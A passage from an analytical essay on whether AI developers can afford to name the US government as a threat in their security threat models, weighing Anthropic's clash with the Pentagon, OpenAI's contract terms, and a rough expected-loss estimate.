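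| Restrict how the government uses the product | Anthropic and, more narrowly, OpenAI | The Pentagon excluded Anthropic and accepted OpenAI's terms | Government contracts, and possibly billions in other sales |

The table leaves out the engineering cost of hardening, which also protects against China and Russia. A threat model that describes attackers by ability leaves readers to work out which countries qualify, so officials have nothing specific to object to.

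For a developer, restricting how the government uses its models seems more dangerous than naming the government as a threat, because a restriction affects what the customer can do. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic said that the appeals court's decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. A developer that published an unwelcome threat model would not be refusing a demand.

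The order of those two responses is still uncertain. The courts disagreed about whether Anthropic's refusal or its public criticism provoked the government, and naming the government as a threat would be a form of public criticism. OpenAI's experience suggests that how a developer restricts use matters too. OpenAI announced limits on the same subjects as Anthropic but accepted the Pentagon's "all lawful purposes" wording, and it kept the work.

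### Is naming unaffordable, or just unrewarded?

The worst outcomes are a stronger argument than the $200 million awards against a supplier naming its own government as a threat. Anthropic depends on cloud companies that are themselves Pentagon suppliers, and a single export decision interrupted sales of its newest models to everyone. Courts blocked the broadest measures against it, but only after customers had begun to pull back, and one designation is still in force. An executive preparing a share offering or a huge computing contract could reasonably decide that one sentence in a security document isn't worth even a small chance of repeating this.

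A rough calculation suggests that these outcomes would have to be quite likely for naming the government to be unaffordable for Anthropic. If naming it carried a 20% chance of losing the company its expected $500 million in yearly public sector business, and a 50% chance of provoking a wider campaign that cost it $3 billion, the expected loss would be $1.6 billion. Both probabilities are invented, and the 50% is deliberately pessimistic. The loss would be painful but affordable, at about 2% of Anthropic's annualized revenue in October. In February, when annualized revenue was $14 billion, it would have been about 11%. A smaller developer with one cloud host could be in much greater danger.

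The calculation leaves out a complete break with Amazon and Google, which could ruin the company regardless of its revenue. Such a break would probably require the government to enforce an order that its own lawyers conceded had no statutory basis.

Developers may avoid naming the US government as a threat because they would gain little from it, rather than because they couldn't survive the consequences. Anthropic openly refused the Pentagon, and the president told every agency to drop it, yet it completed the largest share offering on record eight months after the designation. Publishing a threat model that names the government would be a milder provocation. But Anthropic could tell its employees and customers that its refusal protected something they cared about. A developer that named the NSA would get little in return, since foreign buyers mostly want protection from legal orders and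 cutoffs, employees mostly object to military uses, and federal rules don't require the disclosure. With no reward for naming the government, a company that expects even modest harm from doing so has enough reason to stay quiet.

The evidence fits this second explanation better, at least for the largest developers. But Anthropic is only one company, and it was selling a product customers badly wanted while demand for AI was growing extremely fast. A developer with a weaker model might have lost many of the customers who only hesitated over Claude.
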